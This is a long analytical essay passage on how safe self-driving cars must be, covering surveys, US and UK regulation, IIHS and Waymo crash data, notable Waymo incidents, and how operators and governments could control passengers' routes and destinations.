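If "safe enough" depends partly on values, it makes sense to ask the public. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They gave different people different levels of traffic risk, some for human-driven cars and some for self-driving ones, and asked whether that risk was acceptable. The two kinds of car were equally acceptable when the self-driving ones were four to five times as safe, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths.

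That demand makes the mileage problem worse. A company would need to drive 1.1 billion miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were four times as safe as the average driver, and nearly 1.4 billion to show that they were five times as safe.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*, ran three studies with 4,566 people in total. They found that people wanted very high levels of safety before they would use the cars. They attributed this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average, which leads them to think a car only somewhat safer than average would drive worse than they do. They had little success in changing these views, and warned that such demands could delay a technology that saves lives.

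They treat the second cause as a bias, and it surely is one for many people. But if Sparrow and Howard are right about reckless drivers, most people really are safer drivers than average, and it is reasonable for them to want a car that is safer than average too.

Other surveys also found that people want more than equal safety. Nees (2019) found that most of the American drivers he surveyed wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be, and Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020) concluded that equal safety was "far from enough". The evidence for any particular multiple of human safety is much weaker. Deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car is also different from deciding whether the law should allow it, and most people who took these surveys had probably never been in one. Waymo has plenty of paying customers although nobody can yet show that its cars cause fewer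 deaths than human drivers. But those customers chose to ride, and their choice isn't evidence of what pedestrians would accept.

### American manufacturers certify themselves

The federal government doesn't approve cars before they go on sale in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes performance standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency investigates when a vehicle appears not to comply. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not yet how well software drives, so a manufacturer can truthfully certify a driverless car that drives badly.

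NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP that would have brought it closer to judging the driving. Companies that joined would have reported to the agency, disclosed information to the public and let independent assessors examine their safety work, and might have received exemptions from the equipment standards in return. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to take part, according to Mondaq. An association of carmakers had warned that for most applicants the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of joining. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory.

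NHTSA's reason is a sound objection to a voluntary programme, since an assessor that companies can ignore isn't much use, but it doesn't apply to the council's mandatory version. The agency says it is pursuing the same goals through faster exemptions and simpler crash reports, but neither replaces an independent assessor, and the goal it names is removing unnecessary barriers.

A month later, NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards and gained a way to supervise its fleet more closely. Hunton explains that a condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures. This resembles California's staged permits, except that the federal government decides when the company advances. But NHTSA has this power because Zoox's vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. A company that puts equally untested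 software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel doesn't need an exemption, so NHTSA can't attach this condition.

Federal standards for the driving itself are some years away. On 30 July, NHTSA announced that it would fund a three-year, $5 million consortium called ASCEND, in which experts and companies will gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Even if the work finishes on time, any resulting rule is unlikely before 2029. Hunton advised its clients to see ASCEND as the industry's chance to define the standards rather than wait for NHTSA to impose them. Companies know the most about how their cars fail, so NHTSA needs their help, but it also needs participants who don't sell the cars.

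NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, on subjects that include remote assistance and how a car should behave after a crash. Guidance on post-crash behavior could have helped the woman whom the Cruise car dragged, but it isn't binding.

### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla took a different approach from Zoox. It certified that the Cybercab meets every federal standard, even though it has no manual controls or mirrors, and put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. The investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

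NHTSA wants to know how Tesla reached its conclusion, and in particular whether it decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver. Tesla could argue that a rule about where the driver's foot goes makes no sense without a driver. NHTSA partly agrees and is already rewriting the standards on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and rear-view mirrors, but it says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) noted that Tesla and the government want the same barriers removed and may disagree only about how fast Tesla can proceed.

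The investigation is a fair test of whether self-certification has limits, but it won't show how often the Cybercab's software makes a dangerous mistake. If Tesla wins, the public will learn that a car can lawfully lack mirrors. If it loses, Tesla may have to seek an exemption, as Zoox did. Under self-certification, a manufacturer can usually keep operating while the agency investigates, so Tesla has since been able to take the Cybercab beyond Austin and begin carrying passengers in Dallas.

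Outsiders often can't check a company's claims about its driving. IIHS notes that no national rule requires companies to report how many miles their automated cars travel, so the federal crash reports alone don't give a crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and lets anyone download the data. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of using misleading and incomplete statistics to promote Full Self-Driving, which customers have to supervise. A rule requiring every company to report its miles would let outsiders check that accusation.

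### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the cars. The first requirement rules out a car that is safer than the average driver only because the average includes drunk drivers. The second would matter if cars that met the first requirement led people to travel much more.

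The phrase comes from the existing law on careless driving, in which a court asks whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Judges and juries have long applied this standard to single pieces of driving. Applying it to a fleet is harder because, as with Waymo's ideal driver, nobody knows how many people a careful and competent driver kills per 100 million miles. The rate must be lower than the national average, so proving from deaths that a fleet matches it would take even more miles than proving it matches the average. British officials will have to rely on simulations, scenario tests and safety cases, much as the companies do.

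The larger difference from the United States is that a manufacturer can't certify its own car as self-driving under the Act. The government has to authorise it first, after satisfying itself that the car can drive safely and legally without a person watching. A British official can therefore refuse a weak safety case before the car carries anyone, while NHTSA usually has to wait until the car is on the road and then investigate. The government can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation later, and each authorised car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives.

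This gives Britain a more independent but slower judge. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services allowed earlier under a separate permit scheme. If RAND's argument about delay is right, the wait does some harm, though only a little while fleets are still tiny. An official can also misjudge a safety case, especially if the company wrote it and holds all the data. The Act partly guards against this by making it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they need. In Britain, silence like that of Cruise's employees about the dragging could lead to a prosecution.

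## What driverless operation has shown so far

British officials will have to judge a self-driving car before it carries anyone, but American cities have already had several years of driverless trips. Nearly all the usable evidence concerns Waymo. By both Waymo's count and IIHS's, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do on city streets. They have also passed stopped school buses, blocked an ambulance and stalled during a power cut, most of which doesn't appear in crash statistics.

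### How IIHS counted the crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the 68 percent figure, is the most useful independent evidence so far. It uses the crash reports that companies have had to send NHTSA since 2021. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and around half of their crashes go unreported. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make any driverless fleet look far worse than it is.

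The study started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because General Motors, for example, filed its own report on every Cruise incident, and the contractor handling Waymo's test drivers did the same for incidents in Waymo's supervised cars. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 in which the car was off the public road, a person was driving it, or the event did not count as a crash, such as a parking-gate arm hitting the car. It also excluded two with no usable description, leaving 736 crashes.

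Three researchers classified a crash as "police-reportable" if a reasonable person would have reported it had the car carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually answered no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on each crash, and all three discussed those that remained unsettled. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and included both groups.

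Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened in driverless operation. That is a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. Given the margin of error, the reduction is between 60 and 75 percent.

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
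|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin result means very little. Waymo's cars drove only 555,000 miles there during the study. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance on average, and Waymo had two. (The paper rounds the difference to 3 percent and IIHS rounds it to 4 in its summary.)

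The San Francisco comparison is harder to interpret because the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within the city. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so people driving on Waymo's streets probably crash more often than 2.40 times per million miles, and Waymo's advantage there is probably larger than 35 percent. The official estimate of how far people drive in the area also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, possibly because of an error.

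These results depend heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles, and the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor. They would have had to misjudge about 139 of those 308 for Waymo's rate to match the human one, which is very unlikely. Across all companies, police involvement appeared in the reports for 68 percent of the crashes they judged people would report and only 16 percent of those they judged people would not. If 16 percent of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes should have been counted, its crash rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate. The researchers also counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Counting only the definite ones would leave 25 crashes and a rate 88 percent below the human one.

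Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's car was hit from behind 13 times, a rate 40 percent below that of human drivers. Chance could explain that difference, but it gives no support to the common worry that robotaxis brake oddly and the car behind runs into them. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind only twice.

### Waymo's own figures

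Waymo publishes results for more than five times that distance, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, covering Atlanta as well as the four cities. It groups crashes by how badly people were hurt or by whether an airbag deployed.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
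| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The rate for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The crash count could still rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 percent instead of 95.

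An earlier version of this work has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025 and divides the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any type, though 56.7 million miles might be too few to reveal a worse crash rate in the rarer types.

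In Waymo's newer data, its advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. Its cars had 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these made up almost half of all its injury crashes. Waymo's software has limited ability to prevent other drivers from hitting its cars from behind. The results for cyclists are more encouraging. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but far too few to support a conclusion. By June 2026, Waymo had nine crashes in which a cyclist was hurt, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

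### Why the two sets of figures differ

IIHS's 68 percent reduction covers all police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's 95 percent covers only the most serious ones. The two sources can be compared more closely on injury crashes, where IIHS found 81 percent fewer and Waymo found 82 percent fewer.

The agreement is partly luck, because the underlying crash rates differ widely. IIHS puts the rate at 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's figures for both are more than twice as high. For its own vehicles, Waymo counts every alleged injury to anyone in the crash, including minor ones that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would have reported. For human drivers, it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it multiplies the reported rate by nearly 1.5. Without that adjustment, its 82 percent reduction would be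 about 74 percent.

In Phoenix, adjusting for unreported crashes explains the difference between the two human benchmarks. It raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 injury crashes per million miles to almost exactly Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The two are nearly as close in Los Angeles after the adjustment. But in San Francisco, the adjustment raises the IIHS figure only from 1.27 to about 1.9, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

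Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from where people were driving, because Waymo uses the county rather than the wider urban area and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. That is reasonable, but it makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's 90 percent reduction there would fall to roughly 64 percent if it were measured against IIHS's human rate, with the same allowance for unreported crashes. The true reduction is probably between the two.

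The periods differ as well. IIHS's data stop at the end of 2024, when Waymo had barely started in Austin. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles there, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

Waymo also has an interest in its own results, which is why the IIHS study matters. IIHS did its own counting, but it used the mileage that Waymo chose to publish and crash descriptions that the companies wrote. An error in Waymo's mileage would therefore carry over into the independent study. Teoh and Kidd have also written a checklist for such studies with several of the people who write Waymo's papers. None of this implies wrongdoing, and a company that hides a crash from NHTSA takes a serious risk, as Cruise found.

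### Where the statistics are thin

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes took place. Waymo has since carried passengers on freeways, with worse results. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the company had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo later resumed the service, and in November California barred it from freeways over the same kind of mistake. Nobody has published a comparison with human drivers on freeways.

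Driverless cars also travel empty for part of the day. In 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, nobody was inside the Waymo. About 81 percent of those 31 crashes only damaged property, compared with 55 percent of the crashes in which the Waymo was carrying someone. Traveling empty therefore lowers the injury rate without preventing crashes. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82 percent too, which is a good answer as far as injuries go.

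A crash rate per mile doesn't account for the traffic that empty miles add. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board, which is 37 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent. This matters mainly when a robotaxi replaces a private car, since human taxi drivers also drive empty while looking for fares. Waymo argues that total crashes would increase only if its service raised overall driving by more than 80 percent, but this understates its case. A car with 80 percent fewer crashes per mile could drive almost five miles for each human mile it replaced and still reduce total crashes.

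Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough to settle whether they cause fewer deaths, and the crashes IIHS studied included none.

The largest gap in the evidence is data on companies other than Waymo. The IIHS data include 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but nobody can calculate crash rates without those companies' mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. Waymo says it would support a standard reporting system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their own method can't last, because three people can't keep reading every crash description as the fleets grow. Until the reporting rules change, regulators will have no comparable data for deciding whether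 Tesla or Motional was right to remove its human supervisors.

### Passing school buses in Austin

A low crash rate can leave out dangerous traffic violations, as Waymo's record in Austin shows. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). More cases followed in January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one on 25 March, while children were boarding. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* had already concluded that the recall did not completely fix the fault.

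Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so the 19 cases don't show that Waymo is worse than they are. In one of the January cases, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's fleet also drives farther in a school term than any one person does, so its total can't be compared directly with a single driver's, although a person caught 19 times would probably lose their licence.

Longer supervised testing would probably have found the school bus fault. Waymo's cars drove about 20.5 million miles in Austin between the start of 2025 and June 2026. At that average pace, they would have covered about four million miles between the start of the school term and the December recall, or one known violation every 210,000 miles. The 50,000 supervised miles that California requires would have had about a one-in-five chance of including a violation. A million supervised miles would probably have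 included four or five, and a safety driver would almost certainly have noticed a school bus with its red lights flashing.

So longer testing would very likely have revealed the fault, provided it took place while school was in session. A better-designed test would have revealed it much sooner. If engineers had sent a supervised car out behind Austin's school buses every morning, they might have seen the fault within days.

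The cases after the recall are harder for Waymo to excuse, because by then it knew about the fault and had tried to fix it. It could have put safety drivers back in its Austin cars during the hours when school buses run, and removed them after a few weeks without a violation. That would have cost little and left the rest of the service unchanged.

### Streets that people have closed

Waymo's cars also have trouble with temporary road closures, including the freeway construction zones. Waymo began offering rides in Denver in 2026. In September, one of its cars there drove through a pedestrian-only farmers' market while vendors were setting up, and days later another tried to drive through a construction zone, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*. Waymo said it reviews each case to improve how its cars recognise temporary closures.

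Farmers' markets are predictable, and a supervised fleet that spent a whole season in Denver would have encountered plenty of them. A safety driver would have stopped at the barrier. The length of testing matters more here than the number of miles, because some hazards arise only at certain times of year. A fleet can cover 50,000 miles in a few weeks of summer without encountering a school bus or a snowstorm. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its safety data gets appreciable snow, so the data is a limited guide to the conditions its cars will soon face in Denver.

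This is probably the best argument for longer supervised testing in each new city, and it doesn't depend on how good the software is in general. The company would only have to keep someone in the car until it has seen a year of the changes the city makes to its streets.

### The child in Santa Monica

In late January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the street. She got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was going 17 miles per hour. It braked, struck her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately, according to a Santa Monica Daily Press report on the NTSB's preliminary findings. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

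Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, according to School Bus Fleet. Within days, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 3,067 cars (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB is also investigating and hasn't yet named a probable cause.

The crash statistics include this collision, unlike a passed school bus, but only as one injury crash among many. They don't show whether a careful driver would have hit her. Once she appeared, the software may well have done better than a person, because a driver who needs a second to react covers 25 feet at 17 miles per hour before braking. But a careful driver who saw a line of cars dropping off children might already have slowed to 10 miles per hour. Hard braking from that speed takes about 4 feet, compared with about 11 feet from 17 miles per hour.

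A safety driver could not have done much in the last second. But if safety drivers had repeatedly slowed the car outside schools during supervised testing, engineers could have seen from the record of interventions that the software drove faster there than attentive people do. Engineers can also test this without putting a child at risk, by simulating a child who runs out from between parked cars and checking what speed the software chose as it approached.

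Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is very good: seven injury crashes, compared with the 93 predicted by its benchmark. The response after the impact also compares well with the response in the Cruise collision. The car stayed where it had stopped. A remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB.

### Getting in the way of emergency crews

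On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police officers, firefighters and paramedics. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected treating such scenes as edge cases, meaning situations too unusual to design for, and told the developers to concentrate their resources on the problem.

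The letter is a serious warning but poor statistical evidence. It gives no number of cases, and Mondaq (2026) points out that it names no company and sets no performance standard. Human drivers block ambulances too, and nobody knows how the rates compare. Even without that comparison, driverless cars present a distinct problem because they have no driver whom a paramedic can shout at to move. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, told Bloomberg that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off."

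The best-documented case happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a gunman opened fire outside a bar just before 2 am, killing three people and injuring 15. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, according to an ambulance commander quoted in The Austin Chronicle. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported Waymo's explanation that the car was trying to make a U-turn because it had detected that the road was blocked. A police officer got the car out of the way after a minute or two, but the ambulance had already taken another route.

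The Waymo that blocked an ambulance crew responding to a mass shooting in Austin probably did no harm. Other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds of the call, and the head of the ambulance service said he didn't believe the delay affected any patient, according to Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*. The viral video made the incident look worse than it was. But the AI Incident Database lists a local news report in which Austin officials said that as many as five Waymos had blocked emergency crews that night.

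Longer supervised testing would have helped with part of this. Emergency vehicles are common enough that a test fleet meets them regularly, and a safety driver would notice if the car ignored flares or cones. The failed U-turn would have been easier to overlook. When a car hesitates halfway through a turn, a safety driver takes the wheel, finishes the turn and perhaps marks it as odd but harmless. With no one in the driver's seat, the same hesitation can hold up an ambulance for a minute. Engineers who replay takeovers in a simulator should therefore include awkward stops as well as near misses.

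Waymo hasn't made it easy for the public to judge what it has learned. It declined to attend a city meeting about the ambulance and said it had already answered officials' questions in private briefings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those briefings may be enough to fix the software, but they don't help the next city decide how many driverless cars it is ready for.

### When the remote assistant is wrong

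A remote assistant's wrong answer led to one of Austin's school-bus cases. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". NTSB found that the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

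The software had stopped correctly, and a remote worker's answer led it to move again. This suggests that a human in the loop can sometimes reduce safety. It also suggests that remote assistance can't simply replace a safety driver, who would have been looking at the bus itself rather than at a camera feed from several states away.

A human assistant can help when the software has mistaken an empty bag for an obstacle, but an assistant's mistake about a school bus can be dangerous. Wrongly saying that the bus is active delays the passenger by a minute, whereas wrongly saying that it isn't may lead the car to drive into the path of a child. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that sends a car past a school bus, or have the car keep waiting as long as its own cameras still detect a stop arm.

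One wrong answer doesn't show how often remote assistants make mistakes. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. But Senator Markey (2026), who questioned several companies, told NHTSA in March that their standards and qualifications for this work vary widely. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA proposes that regulators be told which actions a remote assistant can authorise and how the company logs them. That seems a modest request, and the logs would also let someone calculate an error rate.

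Ordinary supervised testing would probably have missed this fault. With a safety driver on board, a remote assistant's wrong answer from Michigan does no damage, so nobody has much reason to record it. In the last months before removing its safety drivers, a company could, at little expense, send every question to the remote assistants as if the car were empty and compare their answers with what the safety driver saw. Even one disagreement about a school bus would alert the company to the problem while a safety driver was still there to prevent harm.

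### A power cut and many cars at once

During a power outage across San Francisco in December 2025, dozens of Waymos blocked roads and backed up at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, according to Futurism's *Immovable Object*. Human drivers also get confused at dark intersections, but cars running the same software can all fail in the same way at the same moment.

Remote assistance can make this worse. Suppose a company has 20 assistants who can each help one car a minute. On a normal evening, perhaps five cars a minute need help, and all get it immediately. If 200 cars reach dark junctions in the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes, and it may need help again at the next junction. In a fleet of 20 cars with the same software and assistants, every car would get help within a minute. Whether or not this is what happened in San Francisco, it shows how a fault can stay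 harmless until the fleet is large.

Longer supervised testing would have revealed part of the problem, because single traffic lights fail fairly often and a safety driver would see how the car handles a failed light. It would not have revealed the pile-up of stopped cars, because each safety driver takes over and drives through the junction, so 200 supervised cars are no more likely to block a city than 20. Another year of testing also might not have included a citywide power cut.

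A company can test for this overload before a blackout happens by sending its remote assistants many simulated requests at once and measuring how long the last car waits. It can also limit the damage by expanding its fleet slowly. A regulator worried about fleet-wide stoppages therefore gains little from keeping safety drivers in the cars longer, and would do better to ask for the test results each time the company wants to add another few hundred cars.

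## The objection that the car decides where its occupants go

Passengers in the Waymos that stalled during San Francisco's power cut could get out and walk, but they couldn't take the wheel and drive home. People who object to driverless cars on grounds of freedom think this dependence matters even when the cars work perfectly. Anyone who wants to stop a person from driving somewhere has to block her way, but whoever controls a driverless car's software can reroute or stop it remotely.

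This objection is about the company that writes the car's rules and the officials who can put pressure on that company, and it doesn't require the car to have desires of its own. Police who want to keep a thousand drivers out of a district need officers and barriers, but a single employee could keep out a thousand driverless cars by changing a setting. Passengers might not notice, since few people looking at their phones know which of two similar streets the car usually takes, and those who do notice may no longer own a car they could drive instead.

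### Five powers over a trip

Control over where people go consists of at least five powers, and a company can hold some of them without the others.

| Power | In a human-driven taxi | In a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the destination | Passenger | Passenger, within the service area |
| Choosing the route | Driver, who may take requests | Software, under the operator's policy |
| Choosing the stopping place | Driver and passenger, by talking | Software, near the point the passenger picks |
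| Refusing a trip | Driver or taxi company | Operator |
| Redirecting or ending a trip under way | Passenger or driver, on the spot | Passenger through the app, or operator from a distance |

Choosing the destination is probably the power people care about most, and it has changed the least. Tesla once proposed to automate part of it. In October 2016, when the company announced that all its new cars would have the hardware to drive themselves, it wrote on its website that owners would only have to get in and say where to go. If an owner said nothing, the car would check her calendar and take her to the assumed destination, or home if the calendar was empty.

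Tesla was offering a convenience, and an owner could override it by telling the car where to go. But people often accept defaults, and someone else can sometimes set them. If an owner's employer can add meetings to her calendar, the car might take her to the office when she gets in half asleep and says nothing.

A car can also influence the destination by suggesting one. *The sinister self-driving car*, a post by the architecture critic David Brussat on the blog Architecture Here and There, quotes a scene that Adrienne LaFrance imagined in The Atlantic. Some commuters want coffee, and their car suggests a Peet's that is slightly out of the way and not on their list of favourites, because Peet's has paid for the suggestion. The commuters can still say no, but they don't know that the suggestion is an advertisement. Labelling it as one on the screen would solve that problem.

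Choosing where the car stops can be a power, even if it seems trivial. Someone with a walking frame may be unable to reach a clinic if the car stops a hundred yards away.

### Routes for sale

Patrick Lin's *What If Your Autonomous Car Keeps Routing You Past Krispy Kreme?* (2014) is about the second power, choosing the route. In its example, a car takes an unfamiliar road past a doughnut shop and asks its owner whether he'd like to stop. The car has a record of his impulsive snacking, and he recently "liked" the doughnut company's Facebook page.

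Lin reasons that free or cheap online services usually depend on advertising, so cars that go online will probably carry advertising too. Many trips have no single right route, because one road is shorter and another quicker, or both are equally long. In those cases an advertiser's payment could determine the route, and Lin thinks this would be legal in at least some circumstances. He concedes that a short detour would hardly inconvenience anyone, and that some taxi drivers already take kickbacks from restaurants, casinos and strip clubs for bringing them customers. But he objects to a third party directing the car for its own benefit rather than the owner's, which he likens to a "mini-carjacking".

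Lin was probably right to concentrate on near-ties between routes, because longer detours cost the operator money. Suppose a robotaxi earns $30 an hour and charges a fare fixed in advance. A one-minute detour costs the operator 50 cents, so an advertiser would have to pay at least that. If one passenger in 50 then stopped for a doughnut, the shop would have paid at least $25 for that customer. A casino might pay that much, but a doughnut shop wouldn't. When two routes take equally long, choosing the advertiser's route costs the operator nothing, so even a tiny payment could determine which one the car takes.

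Small detours could still add up if somebody did pay for them. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week. If an operator added one minute to each of that many rides, its passengers would lose more than 8,000 hours a week in total, and hardly any of them would have a reason to complain.

A route can also harm some passengers without making them late. Lin mentions a recovering alcoholic whose car drives him past a cluster of bars, and a woman whose car takes her towards maternity stores before she has told anyone she is pregnant. The advertiser would use what the company knows about them to choose what they see, which a roadside billboard can't do.

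### Cars that refuse a destination

Lin is less opposed to the fourth power. In his essay, he imagines a car driving a registered sex offender past a school when the law requires him to stay 2,000 feet away, and asks who would be to blame. A car executive had recently boasted at a trade show, "We know everyone who breaks the law, we know when you're doing it," though he added that his company didn't give the data to anyone. Lin asks whether a company that knows this much has a duty to act on it. If a car could detect that its driver was about to violate a restraining order, he thinks it probably should refuse the trip.

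He also points out that part of the purpose of an automated car is to ignore people's reckless orders. *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, from the mapping company HERE, compares the software to a personal chauffeur who carries out a request only if it is safe and legal.

The chauffeur comparison works well when the reason for refusing is a road condition. A chauffeur who won't drive into a flood would refuse any passenger. But to enforce a restraining order, the operator has to identify the passenger, keep a current list of places she may not go, and know the exceptions, such as collecting a child at an agreed time.

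Many refusals would be mistakes because forbidden trips are rare. Suppose one ride in 10,000 would violate an order, and the system catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags one lawful ride in a thousand. Out of 500,000 rides a week, the operator would correctly refuse 45 and wrongly refuse about 500, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistaken. A court can already order an individual to wear a location tag, after a hearing in which he can object. That seems a better way to protect the person who obtained the restraining order, and it also works when the wearer travels on foot.

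### Control by governments and police

A 2018 article in The Conversation argued that the real ethical issues with autonomous vehicles concern power, and called the familiar puzzle of whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash a moral red herring. In its account, an insurer could warn that cover would end in ten minutes and then halt the car. Companies could buy priority routes for their employees. City authorities could clear a road for a dignitary or send a passenger directly to a police station, and a dictatorship could stop people from reaching a demonstration or a church.

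Police already have some of these powers. They close roads for dignitaries, for example, and everyone can see the barrier. The article also describes today's car trips as "private and anonymous", which overstates their privacy, given number plates, roadside cameras and drivers' phones. Its newer and more worrying examples are those in which the authorities pick out one person and leave other traffic alone, because nobody else on the road would see it happen.

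The article predicted that central traffic systems would control the cars and be essential for safety. Waymo's cars instead navigate mostly with their own sensors, and the power to direct them is concentrated in the company that runs them. This is little comfort to someone who fears the state, because a government that wanted to keep people from a demonstration would not need sensors in every traffic light if it could give an order to two or three operators.

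In *Automated Seizures* (2019), the law professor Elizabeth Joh asks what happens to police stops when nobody is driving. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures, lets the police stop a car when they suspect the driver of breaking the law. These stops are most American adults' most common contact with the police, and they may lead to a search or an arrest. Joh expects that connected cars may face remote, automated stops, and notes that some people already discuss them as a desirable tool.

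An ordinary stop takes an officer's time, which limits how many people the police can stop on a weak suspicion. Suppose they are looking for a suspect in a white car, and there are 200 driverless white cars in the district. Officers could pull over a handful. With a remote command they could stop all 200, at least 199 of which would not be the suspect's. A rule requiring police to have a reason to suspect each car they stop would matter much more than it does now, because the shortage of officers would no longer limit the number of stops.

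One proposal would weaken that rule. Pearl (2022) worries that criminals could use fully driverless cars with very little risk of detection, and lists six responses, ordered by how extreme they are. The third would treat people who use these cars as having agreed in advance to be stopped without suspicion. Anyone who needed the car to get to work would have little real choice about agreeing.

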